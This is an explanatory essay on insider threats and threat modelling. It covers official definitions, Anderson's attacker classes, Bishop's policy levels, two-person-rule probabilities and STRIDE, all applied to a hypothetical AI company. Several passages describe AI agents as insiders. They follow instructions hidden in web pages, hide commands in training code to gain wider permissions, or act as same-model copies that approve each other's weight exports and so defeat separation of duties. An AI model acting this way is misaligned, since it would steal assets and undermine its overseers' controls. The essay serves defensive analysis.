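# Insider threats in computer security and AI: what threat models leave out

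## What a threat model is, and who counts as an insider

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information will harm the organisation through that access, intentionally or not. The person may be an employee, a contractor, a supplier's technician or someone who recently left. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council report on computer security in the United States, describes the main ways of limiting this danger as centuries old. Companies have recently begun to give AI systems accounts and permissions too, and some researchers now count those systems as insiders.

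### Threat models, assets and controls

Security engineers decide what to defend against by writing a threat model. In it, they list what they want to protect (the assets), the people or programs that might damage it (the adversaries), the adversaries' access and abilities, and the harms to prevent.

No threat model covers everything. Some threats are more likely than others, as the National Research Council points out, and managers have to choose which ones to resist and how much of the remaining risk to accept. So a threat model can reasonably leave out an adversary. The omission is a mistake if nobody noticed it, or if whoever accepted it misjudged the danger.

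The wording of a single rule can leave an adversary out. Under one of the Council's sample policies, no input from any user except an authorised administrator may cause the system to stop serving somebody else. The Council notes that this covers a malicious or incompetent act by an ordinary user but not a saboteur who cuts the telephone line. The rule also leaves out the administrator, who could stop the service with one command.

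A company that trains AI models and sells access to them over the internet might employ engineers, hire contractors to maintain its computing cluster, and run AI agents that write and test code. Its access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine which account may read, change or run what. Its internal controls are those that limit or check what authorised people and systems can do. For example, access controls may let an engineer's account read the files of a finished model, while an internal control requires a colleague's approval before she copies them off the cluster. The two overlap, since a narrow permission also limits an authorised person.

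Those files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's consent or safeguards. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a message. Internal use means a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, often before release. In the example company, an unreleased model might edit the training code on the cluster that stores its own weights. Organisations do not always know what their agents are doing. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a commentary on government networks, cites a US defence security bulletin in which 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into AI agent activity.

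### Four questions to ask of a threat model

Threat models take very different forms, from a diagram to a clause in a statute. Four questions, about context, control, harm and intent, make them easier to compare. No standards body has issued these questions as a set.

Context is the adversary's starting position, including any access their job gives them. A criminal on another continent starts with the example company's public web address, while the contractor who maintains the cluster starts with a badge, a password and a fair idea of which machines hold the weights. An engineer who lists only the criminal will spend the budget on keeping outsiders out, and none of those defences will stop the contractor, who is authorised to enter.

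The question about control is who has authority over an asset and what checks that authority. "The platform team administers the cluster" answers only the first part. A complete answer also identifies who reviews the platform team, but quite often there is no reviewer.

Harm covers what is lost and who loses it. The National Research Council sorts security needs into confidentiality (who gets to read information), integrity (whether information and programs change only in authorised ways) and availability (whether authorised users can get what they need). An insider who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, one who adds false examples to the training data breaches integrity, and one who deletes the only backup breaches availability. Stealing the weights harms the company first, while corrupting the training data may harm its customers.

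Insiders differ in intent. Some cause harm deliberately, some through carelessness, and some because an outsider has manipulated them, and these cases need different remedies. Fear of prosecution may deter a thief, but it will do little to stop a tired engineer from sending a file to the wrong address. It is not obvious that either punishment or training would stop an AI agent from following instructions an outsider has hidden in a web page.

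### Official definitions of an insider

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides US federal agencies on insider threats, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources" (quoted in *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guide for organisations). The resources include people, buildings, information, equipment, networks and systems. The threat is that the insider will use this access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. The definition therefore covers harm done without malice, but only by people who currently have access.

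Versions of this definition differ on who suffers the harm. In the guidance, it is the insider's organisation. In the Task Force's 2012 wording, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), the harm is to "the security of the United States", as it is in the federal glossary entry in NIST's *insider threat*. An engineer who sold a private company's model weights to a rival would fall under the guidance's version at once, but under the national version only if somebody showed that the sale affected national security.

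The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, uses a broader definition. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is anyone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Examples range from a repair person with a badge to someone who knows the firm's pricing and weaknesses. The harmful acts may be malicious, complacent or unintentional.

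CISA gives two definitions of insider threat, and they differ on people who have left an organisation. The general definition covers misuse of "authorized access or understanding of an organization", so it can apply to a former engineer who remembers how the cluster works. The second, on the same page but written around the agency's parent department, mentions only authorised access. Read strictly, it counts a former engineer who has lost her access as an insider but not as a possible threat, because she has no access to misuse.

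CERT, the security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, initially defined a *malicious* insider as a current or former employee, contractor or other business partner, according to the training course *Insider Threat*. This definition covers former staff but not careless staff. CERT later widened its scope, and Pistillo and colleagues list its 2017 text among those that include unintentional harm. The titles of the institute's handbooks changed in a similar way, from the *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* to the later *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*.

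The official bodies more or less agree on intent. Most of them also count people whose access has ended, though the Task Force's wording is an exception. INSA (2015), an industry association for American intelligence and security work, adopted the wording "has, or once had" after members complained that existing definitions made it harder to run insider threat programmes. The directors of two government security agencies endorsed the result. USALearning's *FAQs*, a US defence training page, likewise counts anyone who has, or has had, access.

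In *Defining the Insider Threat*, Bishop and Gates found no consistent definition of an insider in the research literature. On one page, a RAND report defined an insider as an "already trusted person" with access, and on another as someone with access, privilege or knowledge, without mentioning trust. Bishop and Gates argue that this inconsistency hinders detection research, because different teams may be developing methods to detect different groups of people. They propose treating being an insider as a matter of degree, assessed separately for each resource.

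Most official definitions refer to "a person", which leaves open whether an AI system can be an insider. From here on, *insider* means a person or AI system with any degree of authorised access to any of an organisation's systems, premises or information. *Insider risk* is the chance that this access leads to harm, intended or not. Former staff are included if their access continues after they leave.

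### Malicious, negligent and compromised insiders

Practitioners often sort insiders by how the harm happens. Morey Haber, an adviser at the access-management firm BeyondTrust, uses three categories in Alger (2026), *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates*.

A malicious insider abuses access on purpose. In the example company, this might be an engineer who misses a promotion and copies the weights before joining a competitor. CISA lists missed promotions and bonuses among the grievances behind such acts.

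A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness or error, as when an engineer pastes confidential training code into a public chatbot to find a bug. Carelessness can be hard to distinguish from permitted behaviour. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes a controversy over CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT while he had a temporary exception from his department to use it.

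A compromised insider is one whose account or behaviour an outsider has taken over. For example, someone tricks the cluster contractor into typing his password on a fake login page, then signs in as him. The access controls work as designed and give the intruder the contractor's permissions.

CISA categorizes insider threats differently. It separates negligence (ignoring a known policy) from accident, and adds collusive threats, in which insiders work with an outside party, and third-party threats from contractors and vendors. It has no category for the compromised insider, and lists an employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email under "accidental". Anyone counting insider incidents has to choose between the two schemes, because CISA would class the contractor with the stolen password as an accident, while Haber would class the same case as a compromise.

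The choice can change the totals a great deal. Haber holds that nearly every successful attack eventually uses a trusted identity and so becomes "an insider problem". Taken literally, this would make most computer crime insider crime, and the claim comes from a company that sells tools for managing identities. It still has some merit, because a login with a stolen password looks at first like a login by the account's owner, and only later activity can distinguish them. But the two need different remedies, since better login security would have stopped the intruder but not the engineer with a grievance.

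### The main internal controls

Least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task needs. The example company's web designers would have no permission to read the weights, and an agent that runs tests would get a dummy database in place of customer records. Haber would add a time limit, so that permissions lapse when the task ends, and would apply the rule to AI agents as well as staff. Military systems have a similar rule called "need to know", under which even a person with the right clearance must have a reason to see a particular document. Least privilege still gives access to anyone whose job requires the asset, such as the person who trains the model and needs its weights.

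Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single insider can complete it alone. In the National Research Council's example, one person orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays by cheque, only for an order that was both approved and received. A buyer who invents a supplier fails because the second person will not confirm a delivery that never came. The Council observes that the threat model is implicit in such a rule, and here the adversary is an employee who commits fraud.

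The two-person rule is a form of separation of duties in which a second insider must approve an action. The example company could require it for any export of weights. The rule fails if the two people collude, and it weakens if the second person approves requests without reading them.

Audit logs record who did what, and when. They depend on reliable identification, since an entry made under a shared password does not show which person acted. A log also does not stop anything by itself. The Council wanted organisations to have procedures that bring odd behaviour to someone with the standing to question it, and said "that person must actually make the inquiry".

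The "has or had" definitions count former staff as insiders, which makes it pressing to remove access when someone leaves. CERT's early handbook lists this as a separate practice. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026 and gave new attention to staff who are forced out. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the steps include removing physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted return visits. A company with AI agents also has to deal with any agents that still run under permissions a departed engineer gave them.

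### The claim to test

Security practitioners often complain that threat models focus on outsiders and therefore miss internal controls. Haber applies this complaint to tools, arguing that traditional products look for an adversary who is trying to get in, whereas an insider already holds valid credentials. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the National Research Council, which had none, reached a similar one in 1991. It wrote that technical measures may stop people from doing unauthorised things but cannot stop them from doing what their jobs entitle them to do. It judged that in many organisations the administrative arrangements for noticing and questioning such conduct were "far less satisfactory" than the technical ones.

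In an informal survey for the same report, corporate security officers said they wanted to identify users, limit when and where people could connect, and record attempts at invalid actions. Few asked for a way to confirm that software hadn't changed since the day before. Identifying users and limiting their hours do constrain insiders, but a record of invalid attempts leaves out anything an engineer's permissions allow. A check for altered software is one of the few things that might expose a secret change by an administrator.

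The purchasing rule counts against the broadest form of the claim, since accountants built a whole system of controls to guard against dishonest employees. It is less clear whether CISA's 2026 revision of its insider threat guide does too, because reports differ on what it says about AI. Security Today reports that it warns of privileged insiders who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, which would include the example company's own engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and SecureWorld both describe the new AI material as covering only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people.

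A threat model can leave out insiders in several ways. It may not mention them at all. It may name them but list no control that would hinder them. Or it may omit controls that exist in the finance or personnel department because nobody looked there when writing it, in which case it understates the organisation's actual defences.

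## Why access rules cannot record a user's purpose

Organisations that want to limit their insiders usually begin with access rules. Each rule specifies which action an account may perform on a file, but not for what purpose. A rule that lets an engineer read model weights for her work therefore also lets her read them for a rival. Someone who builds a threat model from a list of permissions will find nothing wrong with her access.

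Computer scientists knew about the problem by the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that the biggest complication in a shared machine is that the "intruder" may be "an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system".

### Anderson's 1980 classification

In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), the security consultant James Anderson put that legitimate user in a separate category. A customer had asked his firm, James P. Anderson Co., to improve the auditing of the customer's computers, and before designing anything he worked out what traces each kind of attacker would leave in the records.

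Anderson sorted attackers by whether they were authorized to use the computer and whether they were authorized to use the particular data or program. Someone not authorized to use the computer commits external penetration, even if they are an employee with a badge to the building. Someone authorized to use the computer but not the data or program commits internal penetration, and someone authorized to use both who abuses that access commits misfeasance. Anderson thought internal penetration was more frequent than external penetration in many installations, partly because an internal user has already passed a major barrier. Two of his three categories cover people who are already allowed to use the computer, so this early work does not fit the complaint that security thinking looks only outward.

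He then ranked three kinds of internal user by how hard it is to find them in an audit log. The masquerader, who signs in with another person's name and password, is the easiest to find. The machine treats him as that person, but his activity is added to the owner's, so the account may show odd hours, extra sessions, unusual volumes of data or unfamiliar programs. A compromised insider's account would look like this.

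Misuse by a legitimate user is harder to find. The user works from their own account on data they are allowed to see, probably at their usual hours, so there may be no "extra" use to notice. Suppose an engineer copies the weights to a test machine every Tuesday to run evaluations, and one Tuesday she keeps the copy. The log entry is the same as the week before. She may then use the copy on a machine that nobody logs.

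Anderson thought it was hopeless to try to detect small misuse, such as a user printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two extra records. He expected to catch someone who transferred very many records or used an excessive amount of computer time, provided that the organisation had established what was normal. That is hard to do, because someone who works at any hour of any day has no abnormal hours. For model weights, volume is also a weak sign of misuse, since a legitimate evaluation may need the whole file.

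The clandestine user, who has or can seize supervisory control of the machine, is the hardest to detect. Such a user can work below the level at which the system makes its records, or suppress them. Anderson called him "the little man who isn't there". Today, the administrator of a computing cluster could be such a user. Anderson suggested that each major component keep separate records, so that one person would have to subvert many of them, and that someone continuously compare the operating system's code with a reference copy. He admitted that separate records would also be more work to read.

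Researchers were still using much the same division in 2008. *08302 Abstracts Collection* (Bishop, Gollmann and colleagues, 2008) summarises a seminar on insider threats at which Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University separated masqueraders from "traitors", who use their own credentials. He expected masqueraders to begin by searching, since they do not know what the system holds. Traitors do not need to search, so he proposed planting decoy documents that send an alert when someone opens them. Sean Peisert of the University of California, Davis, was more pessimistic. He argued that misuse detection fails by definition because insiders are doing their jobs, and that often the best anyone can do is analyse events afterwards. That is a little too strong, given Stolfo's decoys and Anderson's point about excessive volumes, but it holds for an insider who takes only what the job requires.

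### The four levels of a policy

Anderson explained why records of misuse can look normal. Peisert and his colleagues at Davis were more interested in why the rules permit the misuse. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) draws on the Unifying Policy Hierarchy from Adam Carlson's 2006 master's thesis. The hierarchy separates four things that people tend to lump together as "the policy".

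The ideal policy, at the top, allows or disallows an action based on four inputs: the subject *s* (who is acting), the object *o* (what they act on), the action *a* (such as reading or deleting) and the environment *e*, which includes the subject's intent. Carlson imagined an all-knowing oracle that could give the answer for every combination (*s*, *o*, *a*, *e*). The organisation need not have written this policy down, and it may not have decided every case.

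The feasible policy is what a real system could enforce. It covers only (*s*, *o*, *a*) and omits intent, which appears only in the top level. The *s* is now an account, because a computer cannot tell whether the person at the keyboard is the account's owner. The configured policy, one level down, is the settings that administrators chose. The instantiated level, at the bottom, is what people can do on the running system, including anything that software flaws make possible.

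Suppose two requests have the same subject, object and action and differ only in the user's intent, and the ideal policy would allow one and forbid the other. A rule based only on subject, object and action must treat both the same way, so it either permits the misuse or blocks the legitimate work. Better settings cannot help, because the two requests are identical in everything the system can observe.

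A system can observe some of *e*, such as the time of day. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file whose owner allows access only on weekdays between nine and four. But a user who intends to steal the file's contents can also open it during those hours.

Bishop and colleagues define insider threat in terms of these levels. The threat arises where a lower level gives a person privileges that a higher level would withhold. They distinguish two basic violations:

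1. The insider breaks the ideal policy with access that the configured policy gives her. She leaks a file that she may read.
2. The insider breaks the configured policy with access that exists only at the instantiated level. She may log in to a machine, and she exploits a software flaw there to become its administrator.

Written policies also lose meaning for more ordinary reasons when they are implemented. Landis, in a thesis on how organisations turn legal and business requirements into software, calls the result a "policy-implementation gap".

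### An engineer who may read model weights

*A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) works through an example of the first of those violations, in which a statistician named Mary is allowed to read patient records to compile statistics on the spread of disease. An engineer at the example AI company, who is allowed to read a new model's weights to evaluate the model, can go through the same steps.

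| Level | Rule in the example | Access added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The engineer may read the weights in order to run evaluations | None |
| Feasible | The engineer's account may read the weights | Reading for any purpose, by anyone who controls the account |
| Configured | Every account in the evaluation group may read every file in the weights folder | People who have changed teams; other models in the same folder |
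| Instantiated | Any program on the cluster can read the folder, because of a flaw in the scheduling software | Everyone who can run a program on the cluster |

An administrator can repair the lower two levels by patching the scheduler, removing former team members from the group and giving each model its own folder. These repairs eliminate the second kind of violation but not the first, because the engineer can still read the weights in order to sell them.

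Even the repairable levels need attention from people outside the security team. Bishop and colleagues describe a company that disables accounts when employees leave. The rule fails if the personnel department reports a departure late, or if the administrator is ill that day. It also fails if the employee left behind a program that emails important data to her private address every evening, because disabling her password may not stop it.

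The scheme covers AI agents without any change, since Bishop and colleagues allow a subject to be an autonomous agent. If the engineer lets an agent run the evaluations under her account, the feasible policy cannot distinguish her from the agent. Giving the agent a separate account solves that problem, but the policy still cannot record why either of them used their access.

An agent usually receives its task in writing, and the company can keep the text. That text records what somebody asked for, which may differ from the agent's purpose. A misaligned agent, or one that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, could read the weights for another purpose while the recorded task was still "run the evaluations".

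### How wide the definition is

In 2010, Bishop and colleagues redefined an insider as any subject whose rights at a lower level differ from those at a higher one. This also includes people with too few rights, such as a security officer who cannot open the files she is supposed to check. An insider attack still means using rights that exist at the lower level but not at the higher one.

Under either version of the definition, almost everyone with an account is an insider, because no feasible policy records intent. The paper accepts this, stating that its definition "says nothing about which insiders to fear", because most people who meet it pose little or no threat.

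Defining insiders by their access also includes many people whom most readers would call outsiders. *Case Studies of an Insider Framework*, by Bishop, Engle and colleagues, counts a criminal who tricks a bank customer into revealing a password as an insider with respect to that customer's account. It also counts an attacker who plants a program that sends him everything an employee types, although he never enters the company's network. By 2010 Bishop and colleagues had concluded that whether someone is an insider is in a sense irrelevant. They argue that the degree of access is what matters, and that the same defences work against an insider and an outsider who have the same access.

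This seems right about limits on what an account can do, because they apply to whoever is using it, but wrong about other defences. Better login security stops only the criminal, who, according to Anderson, is also more likely to leave abnormal records. A threat model that lists only degrees of access will leave out both differences.

### Degrees of insiderness

Because the definition counts nearly everyone as an insider, an organisation needs a way to rank them. Bishop and Gates, who grade insiders by resource, had already sketched group-based access control. Bishop and colleagues developed it into attribute-based group access control (ABGAC).

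Many organisations assign permissions by job, which is called role-based access control. Attribute-based group access control (ABGAC) can group people by any attribute, such as being in the building after five o'clock. A janitor who can pick up printouts is an insider with respect to paper documents, while a programmer who works from home is not.

The method starts with a *resource pair*, which is an object and a way of accessing it, such as (weights, read). A *resource domain* is a set of such pairs. An *rd-group* combines the domains that an attack would require. The *user group* is everyone whose own access includes the whole rd-group, or {*u* : *D* ⊆ *A*(*u*)}, where *D* is the set of pairs in the rd-group and *A*(*u*) is the set of pairs that user *u* holds.

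For a theft of weights over the network, *D* might be {(weights, read), (outside connection, send large files)}. If the engineer holds the first pair, a network administrator holds the second, and nobody holds both, the user group is empty. No single insider can then steal the weights by this route, which is separation of duties expressed in sets. The engineer and the administrator can still steal the weights together, because their combined access contains *D*.

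The pairs need not involve computers, so the method includes people whom a permissions list leaves out. Before an election in June 2006, some poll-worker supervisors in San Diego County took electronic voting machines home, in some cases for more than a week. Bishop and colleagues count the supervisors' families as insiders, since nobody could realistically keep them away from the machines.

Their main worked example is a company that writes software for recording land ownership and fears that someone will tamper with the code. Its executives score access on a scale from 0 to 100, according to how serious tampering would be:

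- Tom, a system administrator who can reach the servers and the backups, scores 75.
- Judy, the company's president, can reach only the backups and scores 70.
- Kolya, a developer in Moscow who works from home, scores 60. So does his wife Natalya, who lives with the computer.
- Angie, the janitor who sweeps the machine room, scores 50.

The paper calls this scoring unrealistic for several reasons, including that it ignores Judy's power to hire and fire system administrators. The ranking is still useful for deciding where to add locks or logging, and few companies would have thought of Natalya without it.

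ABGAC cannot detect or deter an attack. Kolya and Natalya have the same score whether or not either of them intends harm, and the score will not change when one of them alters the code. Bishop and colleagues say that the method captures means and opportunity and leaves motive to "non-technical investigation".

In 2010 Bishop and colleagues added some of that investigation by including twelve warning signs, such as disgruntlement and disregard for authority. Human resources experts rated the risk of various combinations with only moderate consistency (an R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Bishop and colleagues also acknowledge that no study had compared how common such predispositions are among ordinary employees. Without that comparison, a manager cannot tell whether a disgruntled engineer is dangerous or typical.

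### Partial substitutes for purpose

If an engineer's job requires a model's weights, no access rule can both let her work and stop her from stealing them. Bishop and colleagues note that security controls in such cases try to deter the breach or detect it afterwards, rather than impede access.

One version of this is what the paper calls optimistic access control. The system blocks only actions whose effects nobody could undo, and allows and logs the rest. In the example company, reading the weights on the cluster would be allowed and logged, but sending them outside would need approval because the company cannot recall a copy that has left. The paper pairs this with selective logging, since an unselective log can overwhelm its readers. It describes systems that look for anomalous behaviour as "notoriously imprecise".

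A company could also ask insiders to state a purpose, but they can state a false one. For example, the Union Dime Savings Bank lost $1.5 million to fraud between 1970 and 1973. Its chief teller could issue "error corrections" that reduced the recorded balance of an account, and he used them to hide the cash he was taking. He also moved money between accounts when the bank calculated interest. Customers received no monthly statements, so inactive accounts were safe targets. The fraud was discovered only because the police arrested his bookmaker for something else.

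Bishop and colleagues consider what would have happened if the bank had required a written reason for each correction. The teller could have deleted the entry if he could edit the log, but a log that accepts only additions would have prevented that. He could also have lied about his reason, which no setting could prevent. Even a false reason, though, gives an auditor more to check against other records than a permission alone does.

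Saltzer and Schroeder describe two further substitutes. A *prescript* is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, intended to give a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. A *protected subsystem* is a set of programs that everyone else must go through to reach certain data. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a file from which users can obtain the average of the data but no individual entry.

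The second idea suits model weights fairly well. The company could run an evaluation service on the cluster, and the engineer could submit test questions to it and get back the model's answers. She would never read the weights, and her purpose would matter less because the service does little except evaluate. But some evaluations require examining the model's internal workings, which a simple service would not permit. Whoever administers the service can also reach the weights. The company would have fewer insiders to trust, perhaps two instead of forty, and those two may need a different control.

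### The two-person rule

That control is often a second person. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general principle separation of privilege, and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can hold them. *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* reproduces their explanation that once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information.

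David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney argued in a 1987 paper that the military's system of ranked security labels could not fully describe what businesses need, including separation of duties. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Businesses often want separation of duties to be dynamic. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared himself. A fixed list of permissions cannot express this, because the system has to record who prepared each voucher. Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions with a sensible policy, including separation of duties, yet met neither the US government's security criteria nor Clark and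 Wilson's rules. An assessor who relied on either would have underrated a working internal control.

How much protection a second person gives depends on who the second person is. Suppose that 5 of a company's 1,000 staff would steal the weights if they could. (The number is invented for illustration.) A randomly chosen employee is one of the five with probability 5/1,000, or 0.005. Two randomly chosen employees are both among the five with probability

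(5 × 4) / (1,000 × 999) ≈ 0.00002,

which is about 250 times smaller.

The calculation assumes that one person's dishonesty is unrelated to the other's. In practice the two may work in the same team, share a grievance after a round of layoffs, or answer to the same foreign intelligence service. Let *p* be the probability that either person is bad and *r* the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always alike). The probability that both are bad is

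*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance of a coincidence, and the second is the contribution of whatever the two have in common. For *p* = 0.005 the formula gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both are bad | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000025 | 200 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000075 | 67 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | about 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.005 | none |

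The first row differs slightly from the earlier figure because the formula does not remove the first person from the pool before drawing the second. Most of the benefit disappears at correlations too small for a manager to notice. At *r* = 0.01, the risk is already three times the risk for unrelated people.

### Accomplices and mistaken approvers

Because a thief makes the request himself, the chance that his approver is also willing to steal matters more than the chance that two randomly chosen employees both are. If five of 1,000 employees are willing, a randomly assigned approver is one of the other four with probability 4/999, or 0.4%. If the thief can choose his approver and knows one of the four, the rule gives no protection. If the company assigns approvers at random but nobody follows up refusals, he has about a one in three chance of reaching a willing colleague within 100 requests.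 The rule therefore needs both random assignment and some consequence for a suspicious request.

He can also try to recruit a colleague. Suppose each colleague he approaches agrees with probability *a*, reports him with probability *b*, and otherwise does nothing. If he continues until someone agrees or reports him, he succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 2% and *b* at 20%, that is about 9%, more than twenty times the chance that a random approver is already corrupt. These percentages are invented too, but the formula shows that a company can lower the risk by making it easier to report an approach, without changing its access rules.

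Bishop and colleagues consider whether another teller in the bank case could have carried out the cash. They judge this feasible but less likely to succeed, citing Benjamin Franklin's remark that three may keep a secret if two of them are dead. That is reasonable for a fraud that has to stay secret for three years. But stealing model weights might take an afternoon, and accomplices can more easily keep a secret that only has to last until they have fled.

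An honest approver can also fail. She sees the engineer's request and stated reason but, like the computer, cannot see the real purpose. She can ask questions, and she may know that no evaluation is due this week. But if dishonest requests deceive her about 20% of the time, that is the thief's chance of success, compared with 0.4% for finding a corrupt approver by luck. On those numbers, the quality of the review matters far more than the reviewers' honesty.

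Some designs avoid relying on the second person's judgement. Bishop and colleagues describe one for provisional ballots, which are used in American elections when poll workers are unsure whether someone may vote. The voter seals the ballot in a plain envelope, and a poll worker puts that inside another envelope bearing the voter's name. One official reads the name and decides whether the vote counts, then hands the inner envelope to a second official, who takes out the ballot. Neither official sees both the name and the vote. They can still collude, but neither has to work out what the other intends.

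The problem of correlation becomes extreme with AI approvers. Suppose one agent at the example company requests an export of weights and another approves it, and both are copies of the same model. For human staff, *p* was the share of people who would steal, but here it is the probability the company assigns to the model being misaligned. If one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too. With *r* near 1, the formula reduces to *p*, so adding a second copy, or even a tenth, provides almost no extra protection.

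Copies of a model do not always behave alike, since a copy instructed to look for theft may refuse what another copy has requested. Testing is needed to find out how much different instructions reduce the correlation between copies' decisions. Copies also tend to make the same honest errors, because a document that misleads the requesting agent is likely to mislead an approver with the same weights. An approver model from another developer should differ more, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text. A human approver probably shares fewer of the agent's weaknesses, but an agent can submit requests much faster than a person can read them.

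## What published threat-modelling methods ask about insiders

Access rules cannot record a user's purpose, so whoever writes the threat model has to consider it separately. Software teams often follow a published threat-modelling method, and one of the best known comes from Microsoft.

### STRIDE and the trust boundary

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams six kinds of threat to look for in a design. The initials spell STRIDE:

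- Spoofing means pretending to be another user or system.
- Tampering means changing data without permission.
- Repudiation means doing something and being able to deny it, because no record proves otherwise.
- Information disclosure means exposing information to people who should not see it.
- Denial of service means making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining access beyond one's permissions.

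Several of these definitions assume that the attacker lacks permission. An engineer who evaluates a model has permission to read its weights, so she discloses nothing by reading them and needs no extra privilege. If she later hands a copy to a rival, she probably does it outside the system the team has modelled.

Kohnfelder and Garg's memo ends with threats that software cannot completely address, including "privilege misuse" and the "rogue administrator". They wrote that "there is very little we can do to protect the system" from a rogue administrator, although they thought administrators more often did harm by accident, for instance by browsing the web with full privileges. They left these threats largely to customers' policies and procedures, and asked each product team to record whether it had addressed them.

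In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues turned the list into a procedure. The team draws a data-flow diagram of stores (where data rests), flows (where it moves), processes (the programs that handle it) and interactors (the people and outside systems that send or receive it). Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The team then checks each element for the threats that usually affect it: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for flows and stores, all six threats for processes, and only spoofing and repudiation for interactors. In the engineer's case, the team would check whether somebody could impersonate her and whether she could deny her actions, but not what she could do with her own access.

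The analysis depends heavily on where the team draws the boundaries, which Hernan and colleagues call perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. They say a strict theorist would ignore a flow that lies entirely inside one boundary, since "after all, you trust them", while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They compromise by giving most effort to the most exposed flows. They mention that a database's attackers may be insiders who need it for their jobs, but suggest no particular control for them.

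Practitioners don't fully agree on what a trust boundary, the dotted line in a threat-model diagram, separates. A paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues sets out three meanings of the term, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) defines a boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. By that definition, a team could draw a line between an engineer and an administrator. But the examples in Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, are all technical, such as the line between the public internet and a private network or between two virtual machines, and none separates two jobs. The same guidance does tell teams to challenge the assumption that "all authenticated users have benign intent", so a team that follows it closely should at least discuss insiders.

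The wording of training material can steer people away from that discussion. In an exercise about a blogging system, Salesforce's *Spot the Threats* tells learners that attackers come from outside the web server's trust boundary. Its diagram also places the administrator outside that boundary, so the rule literally includes the administrator, but a learner who takes "outside" in its everyday sense will look for strangers instead.

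### One training pipeline with two sets of boundaries

The example AI company's training pipeline is small enough to model both ways. A supplier sends text files to a data store, which a data engineer cleans and maintains. A researcher runs the training job, and an AI agent writes some of the code for it. The job saves the finished weights in one store and a record of its activity in a log, and the cluster's administrator runs both. The researcher then reads the weights to evaluate the model. The diagram has six flows:

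1. Files go from the supplier to the data store.
2. Cleaned data goes from the data store to the training job.
3. Code goes from the agent to the training job.
4. Weights go from the training job to the weights store.
5. Activity records go from the training job to the log.
6. Weights go from the weights store to the researcher.

If the trust boundary surrounds the company, only one of the six flows, the supplier's files, crosses it. If each role (data engineer, researcher, administrator and agent) has its own boundary, all six cross a boundary. Each flow is open to three kinds of threat, so the number of checks on crossing flows rises from three to eighteen.

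| Threat | Found with a boundary around the company | Found only with a boundary around each role |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger poses as the supplier | The agent starts a job under the researcher's account |
| Tampering | A stranger alters the files in transit | The data engineer adds false examples; the agent changes code that nobody asked it to change |
| Repudiation | The supplier denies having sent a corrupted file | The administrator deletes log entries about his own actions |
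| Information disclosure | A stranger breaks in and copies the weights | The administrator copies weights that he stores but has no reason to read |
| Denial of service | A stranger floods the server that receives the files | The administrator deletes the weights and their backup |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed file gives its sender control of that server | The agent hides a command in the code, and the job runs it with the researcher's wider permissions |

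The contrast is greatest for a team that follows the strict theorist. A team that follows Hernan and colleagues would look briefly at the internal flows even if there were only one boundary, and might find some of the threats in the right-hand column.

The researcher who evaluates the weights and keeps a copy appears in neither column. She receives them through a permitted flow, so her access violates no boundary, however narrowly it is drawn. Two insiders working together are also missing, because the team checks one element at a time. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this weakness when they say they cannot show that individually safe parts remain safe in combination.

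Teams can extend the method to cover the researcher. Shostack does not claim that the table of threats is universal, and suggests that an organisation worried about privacy might add "information disclosure by external entity". The company would then have to consider what each person might do with data the system correctly gave them, and who would notice.

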